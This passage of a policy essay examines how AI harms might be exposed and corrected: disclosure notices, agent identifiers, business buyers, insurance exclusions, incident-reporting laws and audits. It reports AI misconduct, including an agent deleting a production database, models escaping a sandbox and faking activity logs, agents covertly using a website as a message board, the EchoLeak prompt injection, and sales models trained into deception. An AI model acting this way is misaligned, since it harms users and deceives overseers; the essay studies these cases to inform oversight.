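Unlike the other laws, American mortgage rules let outsiders find a pattern in lenders' decisions even if no applicant suspects one. Lenders report each application to the government, and the public version of the data includes the outcome, the applicant's race and the automated underwriting system the lender used. In 2021, journalists at The Markup used this data to show that lenders were 80% more likely to reject Black applicants than similar white ones. Lenders objected that the public data leaves out credit scores.

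State rules mostly require notice. Illinois has required employers to disclose their use of AI in hiring since January 2026. From January 2027, California will require businesses to give notice before they let automated technology replace human judgment in decisions such as hiring and lending. New York State requires shops that personalize prices to display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data", and New York City's hiring-audit law also requires notice. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 but postponed it before it took effect.

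| Rule | Does notice reach the person? | Does it name the system? | Can anyone compare cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Yes, when they deal directly with AI | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 26 and 86 | Yes, but an explanation only on request | Not required | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 and access rights | Partly, through privacy notices and on request | Not required | Only if people pool their answers |
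| US credit notices | Yes, after a refusal | The credit agency and score, not the lender's model | For mortgages, through separate public data |
| Illinois hiring law | Yes | Left to state regulators | No |
| California automated-decision rules | Yes, before the decision | Not required | No |
| New York price label | Yes, with the price | No | Shoppers can compare prices among themselves |

Notices can also become too common to be useful. If every employer puts the same AI notice on its application page, applicants still can't tell which rejections involved AI.

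### Identifiers for agents

When an AI agent emails a stranger or joins an online discussion, the person it contacts could react at once if they knew it was an AI. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include traceable identity among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. They also call for research on ways to identify and authenticate agents so that others can trace their actions.

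In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running instance of a system, such as a single chat session, its own identifier. Someone dealing with an instance could use the identifier to look up information such as the system's safety certificates, and an investigator could use it to find out whom to question after an incident.

On the web, an identifier can be a digital signature. The agent's operator keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature against the public one. In 2025, OpenAI began signing the requests of ChatGPT's browsing agent this way. If an agent using false identities approached a software maintainer, the maintainer could treat a missing signature as a warning, but only once most honest agents sign their requests.

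People who want to deceive others will leave the identifier out. The Zurich researchers had to hide their use of AI or the experiment would have failed, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can hide theirs too. A platform could require every account to prove whether a person or an agent controls it, but then ordinary users would lose some anonymity. A permanent identifier could also let websites track the person an agent works for.

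A valid signature proves only who holds the key. Bengio and colleagues point out that an agent's developer, its deployer, cloud companies and open-source projects share responsibility for it. If the identifier names only the deployer, a fault in the model could look like unrelated failures at different companies.

nH Predict never contacted Frances Walter, so identifiers on messages wouldn't have helped her. Her insurer would have had to print the tool's name and version on the letter that ended her payments. Walter and Dolores Millam had different insurers, but both lived in Wisconsin and lost their payments just after a date that an algorithm had predicted. With the tool's name on the letters, a local lawyer or nursing home could have connected such cases years before anyone mentioned an algorithm to a reporter.

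## Do business customers punish what the public would punish?

Unlike their members, the insurers that used nH Predict could see that a tool had made a prediction, whose tool it was, and how often patients won on appeal. Business customers often have similar information about an AI system, and the developer depends on their money. They probably punish failures that hurt their own business more reliably than the public does. There is much less evidence that they punish harm to anyone else, except where the law makes them pay for it.

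### What buyers can see and demand

A chat user judges a model by a handful of answers, while a company can test it on thousands of its own documents. Suppose one model gets 1% of invoices wrong and another gets 2% wrong. Someone who checks 200 invoices from each would expect two errors from the first and four from the second, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A company that checks 10,000 from each would expect 100 and 200 errors, a gap that would almost never be due to chance. Businesses that check the output can therefore reject a model for small, repeated errors that would never cause a scandal.

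Business customers also often hold the logs, and they can ask for better contract terms or switch to another developer. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first half of 2026, so a complaint from one of them should matter far more to the company than one from a chat user. If the developer responds by fixing a model it also sells to others, they get the fix too.

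But businesses also want to keep their data confidential, as in the dispute over Anthropic's retention rule, and confidentiality can hide a fault that affects many of them.

### Agents that companies withdrew

Companies seem to withdraw agents that fail. In Sinch's *The visibility gap that's dividing leaders* (2026), 78% of technical leaders and 69% of business leaders reported shutting down or rolling back a live AI agent. Sinch is a vendor that sells communication services to businesses, and the chapter with these figures omits the number of respondents. A "rollback" could mean anything from an afternoon's pause to a canceled project.

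The leading cause of rollbacks, at 44%, was exposure of customer data. This harms the company's own customers and can be expensive under data protection law, so a self-interested buyer would punish it.

Rolling back an agent also punishes the model's developer less than switching to another developer's model. The company can turn the agent off, add a restriction and turn it back on with the same model. In the survey, 38% of technical leaders said their teams spent more than half their time on such guardrails. These guardrails protect one company, as Replit's separate databases did, but don't change the model. The developer may see a brief dip in usage and never learn why.

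The people who choose suppliers may not hear about the failures either. Sinch attributes the gap between technical and business leaders partly to business leaders not knowing about rollbacks, although the two groups may have understood the question differently. In healthcare, 36% of top executives said their guardrails were fully mature, compared with 18% of the directors and managers who build them. An executive who believes the guardrails work has little reason to press the supplier for a better model.

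### Insurers

An insurer sees claims from many businesses, so it could notice a fault that looks like bad luck to each of them. It could then charge more to cover a model with a poor record, or require that a person review certain decisions. So far, many insurers have preferred not to cover the risk.

Insurers used to cover AI losses implicitly, through policies written for other risks, but are now adding explicit terms, according to the law firm Fenwick. Some of these terms grant coverage, but more of them exclude it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy forms, introduced exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. Insurers had asked for them, according to Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

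Insurers can choose whether to attach these forms to a policy. Insurance Journal (2026) quotes Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM, who described a "major shift" and said insurers were increasingly applying to state regulators to use three of the exclusions. Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap* adds that some insurers have introduced "absolute" exclusions, which remove coverage if AI use or development is involved at all. This is good evidence that the market is moving toward excluding AI, but applications to regulators don't show how many businesses now have a policy with these exclusions.

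General liability insurance pays when a business injures outsiders or damages their property. If the policy excludes harm caused by AI, the business pays for that harm itself, which gives it more reason to choose a model carefully. But a blanket exclusion applies equally to well-tested and poorly tested models, so the business gets no extra reward from its insurer for choosing the better one. An insurer that owes nothing also has no reason to investigate what went wrong.

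This could change if insurers start to price the risk. In Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*, Darryl Smith, a partner at the law firm Clyde & Co, described the forms as an important step in helping insurers define, price and manage AI risks. Premiums that depended on a model's record would put pressure on its developer.

### When the victims are not customers

The main weakness of business customers as selectors is that they have most reason to punish harm to themselves. Economists have tested a similar idea on older kinds of corporate misconduct, using share prices. They first estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market. The abnormal return on a given day is then

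AR = R − (α + βR<sub>m</sub>)

Here R is the actual return on the company's shares, R<sub>m</sub> is the return on the whole market, and α and β come from the company's earlier trading. If the shares fall by more than fines, damages and other legal costs can explain, the rest of the fall is an estimate of the reputational penalty, which is what investors expect the company to lose when customers, suppliers and lenders trust it less.

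In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly applied this method to companies that broke American environmental law. They found that the companies' share value fell significantly, but only by about as much as the legal penalties. They concluded that polluters are disciplined mainly by the law, not by lost reputation.

*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, from the asset manager Mirova, covers 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, with known penalties for 148. Share values fell by an average of 1.69% when the press first reported an allegation and by 1.58% when the authorities announced formal charges. When the researchers excluded cases that first became public at settlement, lost reputation accounted for about a fifth of the fall, an amount they could not distinguish statistically from zero. Earlier work by the same researchers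 attributed over 90% of the fall to lost reputation in fraud cases, where the victims are people the company trades with.

The sample ended before social media, and its violations came from a single newspaper's reports. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) partly addresses the first problem by reproducing the original result and then repeating the analysis on more recent cases. Share prices fell by less than in the original sample, and the average reputational penalty was still insignificant.

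In *Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Reaction*, Flammer (2013) studied environmental news about listed American companies from 1980 to 2009 and found that share prices fell significantly when companies behaved irresponsibly. This result and the earlier one can both be right, despite seeming to conflict, because the fall in share prices could simply reflect the fines that investors expect.

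British financial regulation provides the cleanest comparison. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) examined announcements from 2001 to 2011, when British regulators normally kept an investigation secret until it was over, then announced the misconduct and the penalty together. Private lawsuits rarely followed, so investors learned nearly everything on one day. The study narrowed 341 announcements to 83 involving listed companies or their subsidiaries, then excluded cases with earlier leaks, unspecified compensation, changes of ownership or other company news at the same time, which left 40.

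In 26 of the 40 cases, the misconduct had hurt customers or investors, for example when a company sold people unsuitable financial products. Over three days, these companies' shares fell an average of 2.62% more than expected given the market's movement. In the other 14, the victims were outsiders, for example when a bank failed to guard against money laundering. Those companies' shares rose 0.24%, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Across all the cases, reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines.

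With only fourteen cases, the published statistics imply a margin of error of more than two percentage points around the 0.24%, so a moderate penalty for harming outsiders remains possible. But the difference between the two groups was statistically significant. The environmental studies support the same conclusion, as do Volkswagen's car sales, which were higher in 2016 than before the scandal.

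People harmed by an AI system can be customers of one company involved but not of another. An older applicant screened out by a hiring tool is usually not a customer of either the employer or the tool's developer. A patient can leave her insurer, but she has no business to withdraw from an outside company that built the insurer's software. If share prices are any guide, the hiring tool's developer has the least to fear from lost business, and its product may affect the most people.

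### What companies tell their investors

American securities law requires listed companies to disclose material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. If companies expected harm to outsiders to cost them money, they would therefore have to warn their shareholders. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Simeon Allmendinger and colleagues compared these warnings with what later went wrong.

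The researchers collected 9,001 AI incidents, dating back to 2016, from three public databases, and 18,229 securities filings from 328 companies that had provided or used the AI systems involved. A language model sorted the incidents and filings into 24 types of risk, and a human coder who checked 100 of each mostly agreed with it. For the 1,901 incidents with filings from both before and after, the researchers checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk at either point.

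| Did the company disclose this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

Companies had disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, which include errors, unreliable behavior and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society as a whole, such as disinformation or damage to the news media. For example, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had disclosed no matching risk when a change to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. It had disclosed a matching risk for another incident that month, in which its Gemini chatbot told a student to die.

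Even when a filing covered the right type of risk, the matching passages often named only the company as harmed. This was true for 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents involving AI safety, failures and limitations. The companies reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%, in their filings.

Companies that only used an AI system were the least likely to have warned of the relevant risk beforehand. They had done so in 24% of cases, compared with 58% for companies that only supplied one. The researchers suggest that companies using AI may rely on general warnings about defective products. Either way, investors learn less about AI risks from these companies than from suppliers.

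Disclosure has improved a good deal. The share of incidents whose risk type the company never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For discrimination and toxic content that demeaned groups of people, the share fell from 85% before 2024 to 3% since, but for harms to society it only fell from 99% to 96%. The researchers can't tell whether ChatGPT's release, new laws or something else caused the improvement.

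The researchers list five limitations:

- The incident databases miss unreported failures and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies.
- The sample covers only companies registered with the American securities regulator. It leaves out private ones such as OpenAI, which appears in more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.
- A match on risk type doesn't mean that the filing described the incident well. Almost half of the valid matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI.
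- The language models that did the sorting may have made mistakes.
- The study measured disclosures, not costs. An undisclosed risk may have cost the company nothing, or it may have cost something that the company didn't report.

The sample leaves out failures that stayed private. The study also supports the objection to business buyers only indirectly, because it measures what companies told investors, and a buyer might drop a harmful model without calling it a material risk. Still, a large and consistent gap between harms to the company and harms to society is what we would expect if companies mainly watch their own costs.

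### Can buyers reward deception?

Buyers may ignore harm to others, and they may even prefer a model because of the behavior that causes it. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* by training language models to compete for customers, voters and social media users.

In the sales experiment, a model wrote two pitches for the same electronics product, based on a real description from Amazon. Twenty simulated customers, played by GPT-4o mini with different personalities, commented on both and chose one. The researchers then trained the model on the pitches that most customers preferred. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. Afterwards, the trained models competed against their untrained versions on new products, and GPT-4o checked the pitches for claims that misrepresented the product.

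| Model and training | Contests won against the untrained version | Pitches that misrepresented the product |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | – | 2.28% |
| Llama, winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.41% |
| Llama, winning pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, untrained | – | 0.91% |
| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.1% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, winning pitches and comments | 50.5% | 1.27% |

The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deception, but these figures come from different training methods. The 14.0% is also a relative increase, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches in every thousand. In one misleading pitch, the model advertised a watch case as "soft and flexible silicone", though the product description never mentioned silicone.

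Deception often rose with success in these experiments, but not always. Misrepresentation by the trained Qwen models rose by 40–57% in relative terms, but they hardly sold more than before. Training on customers' choices can therefore make a model less honest without much benefit to the seller. In the social media experiment, disinformation from one model nearly tripled as its posts became more popular, while disinformation from the other fell.

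Real people also chose the trained Llama model's sales pitches over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The test didn't show that false claims caused this preference, because most of the pitches contained none.

Nobody in the experiment received a product. A real customer who ordered a silicone watch case and got hard plastic might return it and leave a bad review, which would give the seller a reason to correct the model. This protection is fairly good for watch cases but much weaker for something like a pension or a training course, because buyers may take years to discover that the pitch misled them, if they ever do.

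A company using such a model might not realize it was rewarding false claims, because its sales would rise and three extra false claims per thousand pitches would be easy to overlook. OpenAI made a similar mistake with GPT-4o when it took users' approval as a sign of quality. In terms of the selection threshold, the business gains from the false claims while its customers are harmed by them.

### Making buyers pay for harm to others

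El and Zou point out that the public usually suffers the harm from deceptive AI, and that the organizations using it may answer for that harm only when a court finds them liable. Liability could give buyers a reason to care about harm to the public. If an employer had to compensate the applicants its hiring tool wrongly rejected, it would press its supplier for a tool that didn't make those mistakes.

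The environmental evidence partly supports this reply. According to Mirova, share losses rose with the size of the eventual fine or damages, so investors took legal penalties seriously even where customers didn't seem to react. In a VoxEU article, Armour, Mayer and Polo drew the same lesson from their own results and argued that regulatory penalties should be much greater when the victims are outsiders.

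As an example from AI, *Whose Risks Count?* cites Meta, which shut down Facebook's face recognition in November 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement in Illinois. But the law can also leave victims to bear the harm. Companies never disclosed the type of risk for 42% of incidents involving fraud, scams or manipulation. In many of these incidents, people misused an AI system, for instance to place deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook, and the law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post.

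Liability also has to be likely enough to deter a business. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a biased hiring tool saves an employer $200,000 a year and costs rejected applicants $1 million in lost wages. If the applicants have a 10% chance of winning full compensation, the employer expects to pay $100,000 and still profits from the tool. The employer would expect to lose money only if the applicants' chance of winning rose above 20%, or if the court could award more than $2 million at the same 10% chance. Applicants are unlikely to win compensation when they don't know that a tool assessed them.

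Insurance can weaken or strengthen this pressure. A policy that covered the claim at a flat price would remove much of the employer's reason to be careful, so the new exclusions help. But they may also leave a small company unable to pay the people it harms.

Liability also gives a company a reason to avoid looking for faults in its AI. An employer that compares its hiring tool's results by age may discover a bias and fix it, but the comparison also creates a record that applicants could use against the employer in court. For some companies, it would be cheaper to keep fewer records than to change the model, unless the law required them to keep the records or report incidents.

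## Can incident reporting replace public exposure?

Incident reporting can partly replace public exposure, mainly where a developer would fix a fault if it knew about it. The AI reporting laws of December 2026 achieve less than that, because they cover few of the failures that occur in ordinary business use and the public can read almost none of the reports.

Reporting works only if someone detects the failure and has a duty or a reason to report it. The report must then reach a body that can either penalize the company or warn others with the same problem. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) studied reporting systems in nine American industries and called these two goals accountability and safety learning. They found that few systems pursue both, because people are less willing to report something that could get them fined.

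The two goals also affect later models differently. A fine makes a faulty model less profitable, so it adds to the loss L in the selection threshold. A shared lesson can lead the developer to change the next model even if the current one loses no customers.

### Four reporting duties

The EU's AI Act contains two incident-reporting duties. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", report to the European Commission's AI Office. Under Article 73, providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, report mostly to national authorities. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that Article 73 took effect on August 2, 2026, although the EU has postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems. Article 73 will therefore probably produce few reports before December 2027.

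California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 2027, cover only developers of the most capable models, called frontier models.

| Law | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | No duty to publish |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | No duty to publish |
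| SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours in an emergency | A state report on incidents, starting in 2027 |
| RAISE Act | A few frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | 72 hours, according to the governor's announcement | No duty to publish |

Under the AI Act, an incident is serious if it leads to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
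- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

California's SB 53 sets a higher threshold for reporting. It mostly covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause a catastrophe, which a California State Assembly analysis defines as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

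Article 55 and the two state laws make the developer responsible for reporting incidents. But in private deployment, the customer usually sees a failure first, and a developer with a zero-retention contract may never see it. SB 53 partly addresses this by letting any member of the public file a report, but someone who doesn't know that an AI system acted can't report what it did.

The reports are also hard for outsiders to see. Mengesha and colleagues point out that European reports go to different authorities, with no mandate to combine or publish them. In California, the public can't obtain reports through records requests, according to CalMatters (2025). The state shares them with the governor and legislators, sometimes after removing what companies call trade secrets.

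Article 73 gives authorities the strongest powers to act on a report. They may order measures within seven days, including product recalls, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The provider must investigate promptly, and under the Commission's draft guidance it must tell the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect the analysis. SB 53's penalties are light by comparison. A large developer faces up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny, and Anthropic took in about that much every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026.

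### A deleted database

Wei and Heim's examples of AI harm include a system accidentally deleting all of a company's code. None of the four reporting duties clearly covers such an event.

At PocketOS, a coding agent running a Claude model deleted the company's production database. Routine coding is not a high-risk use, so Article 73 wouldn't apply. Article 55 would apply only if the deletion counted as serious harm to property, which is doubtful because the company is small and its host recovered the data within days. The deletion fell below California's threshold because no one was killed or injured and the damage was far less than $1 billion. The RAISE Act, which also has a very high threshold, was not yet in force.

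No report to any of these authorities is publicly known. Railway, the hosting company that made the most useful correction, had no duty under these laws because it didn't supply the AI. If the same agent deleted databases at fifty companies, each case could fall below the threshold, and the authorities might not learn of the pattern.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The intrusion at Hugging Face was far more serious, but it didn't trigger California's law either. At a legislative hearing on August 10, an official from the state's Office of Emergency Services said it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons: the intrusion caused no death, injury or catastrophe, and it began in a kind of safety evaluation that the law excludes.

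The second reason is open to some doubt. SB 53 also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, except in an evaluation designed to bring out that behavior. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill, but METR reported 16 days after the hearing that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. A report would still have required evidence that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, so the official's conclusion may well have been right.

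Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Because the reports are confidential, outsiders can't easily tell whether developers have had nothing to report or have failed to report incidents. OpenAI has since called for a stronger law.

Herbosch (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI disclosed the intrusion to the EU's AI Office, and argues that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. One reason is that the Act exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market. The Hugging Face intrusion involved GPT-5.6 Sol as well as an unreleased model, so a future intrusion by unreleased models alone might be harder to cover under the Act.

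Two other OpenAI incidents show how unevenly the reporting duty works. Between May 11 and July 2, thousands of agents used DseWiki, a German website for software developers, as a message board. After outside researchers made this public, the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI but declined to say when, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI reported because of the law or because of the publicity. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems. The AI Office knew about it anyway and was in contact with the company. According to Euractiv, the law doesn't make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

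The AI Office sent its first binding requests for information on August 29, some of them about model safety and monitoring, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate a model itself. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' intrusions, Euronews reported, but it was still unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from tests. These powers could eventually have real consequences for developers. But in the cases so far, the public learned the details from the victim, outside researchers and the developers' own statements, not from a report to a regulator.

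### What an agent report should contain

SB 53's reporting form must collect the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a frontier model. The last item would let the state count failures inside the laboratories, but these details would seldom be enough to find an incident's cause.

Ezell and colleagues therefore separate what every report on an agent should contain from what companies should keep in case investigators ask for it.

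| Information | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Logs with sensitive details removed | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, with times and identifiers |
| System | Exact model and system version, non-sensitive settings, links to public documentation | Training and testing records, and a log of changes for each new version |
| Tools | Names, versions, and what each tool allowed the agent to do | What the agent tried to do, how it gained access, errors, and each tool's state before and after |

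In an incident report on PocketOS, the most useful entry would have been how the agent gained access, because other companies could then have looked for stray tokens of their own. The exact model version would have let an authority check whether the same model had done this elsewhere.

Most public accounts of AI incidents leave out the logs and reasoning traces that would explain the AI's behavior. In the EchoLeak security flaw, for example, an attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, to reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it, but the public notices omit these records, so outsiders can't properly judge whether the fix was adequate.

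Reporting an attack requires still more records. Pustozerova and colleagues, who collected the views of 23 experts, want reports to include what an agent read from and wrote to its memory, and which tasks it passed to other agents. The AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, kept for at least six months, but doesn't specify that they must record tool calls or changes to memory. An attacker who plants instructions a little at a time might go undetected for more than six months.

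Much of this information is private or commercially valuable. A complete log can contain a customer's files and employees' personal data, which European privacy law protects. Investigators may also need the developer's model and the code around it to reproduce a failure. Ezell and colleagues suggest letting them work on the developer's premises or through a secure connection, which would protect trade secrets better than handing over copies. A central database of reports would attract hackers, because it would describe weaknesses that companies might not have fixed yet.

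These protections restrict full details to a small group, often regulators who may lack the expertise to analyze them. Ezell and colleagues therefore call for making some of the details public, or for regularly reporting trends to an oversight body.

### Aviation and the railroads

The best-known confidential system is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since the 1970s. NASA runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and with some exceptions the FAA can't use the reports to punish anyone. Wei and Heim attribute the system's success to these protections and to the aviation industry's part in designing it. The system has uncovered hazards that no other source revealed.

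Incident reporting also collects near misses, which could have caused harm but didn't. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents had caused no harm and fewer than 1% had caused major harm. An AI law that required reports only after a death would miss most of this information. If an agent tries to delete a live database but lacks permission, the attempt is a useful warning, and the company involved has less to be embarrassed about than PocketOS's suppliers did.

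But when the American railroads copied the aviation system, also with NASA in charge, only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. AI may resemble the railroads more than aviation. Wei and Heim point out that AI developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical information. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programs also depend on labor unions, which barely exist in AI.

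Aviation has the further advantage that confidential reports supplement well-publicized crash investigations. An airline that ignored the lessons would risk a public disaster. In private AI use, confidential reporting might have no such public pressure behind it.

### Drugs, cars and data breaches

Voluntary reporting can be useful even when nearly all incidents go unreported. In a 2006 review of drug safety studies, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reportedly found that a median of 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported. At that rate, fifty similar reactions would produce about three reports, which might be enough for a central body to notice a pattern. Failures of an AI model with many customers could be noticed in the same way. An internal tool in one office has fewer failures that could be reported, and its users may all have the same reason to stay silent.

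A legal duty to report can bring in far more reports. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers with this duty submit 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the US drug regulator's central database.

Automated driving in the United States, where companies must report certain crashes, is a closer model for AI. Mengesha and colleagues rank vehicle crash filings among the most direct evidence available to researchers, well above news reports. But a crash is easier to define than a bad summary of an insurance claim, and comparing companies by their crash counts also requires figures on miles driven.

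Companies can also exploit vague definitions. In earlier investigations by the US road safety regulator, carmakers denied that defects existed or that they affected safety, and one later recalled cars for the problems the regulator had identified. Similarly, some states' data breach laws exempted breaches of encrypted data, so companies didn't report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%, according to a 2023 study by Aniket Kesari that Wei and Heim cite.

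Kesari also found that identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1% where companies had to report breaches to the state attorney general. This is encouraging for AI incident reporting, because having to report to an official who can sue seems to have made companies more careful. However, the same laws generally require companies to tell affected customers too, so reporting to the attorney general may not account for the whole drop.

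### Putting safety records in front of investors

Evidence from American mines suggests that it matters where a report appears. Inspectors' safety records were already public when a 2010 law required listed companies to include them in their financial reports. In a 2017 study, Hans Christensen and colleagues compared these companies' mines with others and reportedly found that injuries and safety citations fell by a little over a tenth after the change.

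If that result is right, companies responded to publicity where investors would notice it, even though the information was not new. Mine owners could have recorded fewer injuries without preventing any. But inspectors issue the citations, and those fell too, so under-recording is less likely to be the whole explanation.

A similar rule for AI could require listed companies to disclose serious failures of the systems they sell or use. *Whose Risks Count?* found that they rarely do so now. Unlike most AI reporting laws, such a rule would cover businesses that use AI as well as developers. It would not cover private companies, and investors might ignore harm to outsiders unless they expected it to lead to fines.

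### Confidentiality or publicity

Confidentiality encourages people to report problems but reduces the penalty for having them. Whether it helps depends on how many reports lead to a correction. The invented coding agent discussed earlier gains 5% more use per generation by skipping tests. Suppose a confidential system gives a 30% chance per generation that a report of this shortcut reaches the developer, who loses no customers. About one in six of these reports would have to lead the developer to remove the shortcut to stop it from spreading.

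Now suppose the reports are public and exposure halves the model's use, but reporters become so cautious that the chance of exposure falls to 5%. The shortcut would still gain 2.5% per generation from changes in use alone. Public reports could therefore put less pressure on the developer than confidential ones, despite the heavier penalty. If the chance of exposure stayed above 10%, lost use alone would make the shortcut decline.

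The developer's interests matter as much as these numbers. Hardly anyone benefits when an agent deletes a database, so a confidential warning should often be enough to get the problem fixed without a scandal. But an insurer that saves money when a tool cuts off care too early may read the same kind of report and do nothing, so fixing that problem probably requires pressure from a regulator, a court or the public.

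Confidentiality also matters more for individuals than for companies. An engineer who voluntarily reports a mistake could lose their job, and in one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. A company with a legal duty to report has a weaker case for confidentiality, because it can be punished for staying silent. It may still interpret that duty narrowly if reports become public, so the threshold for reporting has to be clear.

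Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need separate systems for learning from incidents and for accountability, as aviation has. For AI, an independent body could take confidential reports of near misses from employees and customers, while developers and large business users would have to report serious failures to a regulator. The regulator could publicly identify the model and describe the fault and the correction without naming the customer or releasing its files.

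California's first incident report, due in 2027, could be a small start. Customers couldn't tell from totals alone which models to avoid, but if the report also describes the faults, other developers could at least test for them.

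## Can audits and outside evaluators replace public exposure?

Audits can partly replace public exposure. Auditors search for faults, so they can find problems that no customer or victim would report. But auditors who depend on the companies they audit tend to find fewer problems, and most of the new schemes for auditing AI seem to keep that dependence. The schemes also focus on the developers of the most capable models, while the companies that use those models get much less outside checking.

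### What an auditor can examine

An auditor tests a model by giving it tasks and studying what it does. An auditor who gave a coding agent a hundred jobs and checked which software tests it had actually run would soon learn that it skips some, even if its customers had never noticed. The same auditor would probably not have foreseen the deletion at PocketOS, which depended on a stray access token and a hosting company that carried out deletions immediately.

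An audit of a company's procedures examines, for example, who can stop a release and what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm. Such an audit at OpenAI might have revealed that the July hacking tests were running without the usual monitors. But a company can follow its procedures and still release a bad model. OpenAI's launch process for the sycophantic GPT-4o update included several checks, but none measured sycophancy.

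To learn whether an insurer's internal tool leaves medical letters out of its summaries, an auditor has to examine the deployed system, including the model, the software around it, the insurer's data and the employees who rely on the summaries. The auditor must compare a sample of summaries with the original files and check which claims the insurer then refused. This requires the insurer's cooperation or a legal power to enter, and the findings may not apply to other insurers.

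### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily have had to hire an auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees to carry out, so auditors were presumably skipping some measurements.

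With the regulator's help, the researchers randomly divided 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, 240 plants carried on hiring their own auditors, while the other 233 came under a new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
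- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new system made these false reports about 80% less likely. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest auditors.

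The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a moderate drop that came mostly from the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to lose from a truthful report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

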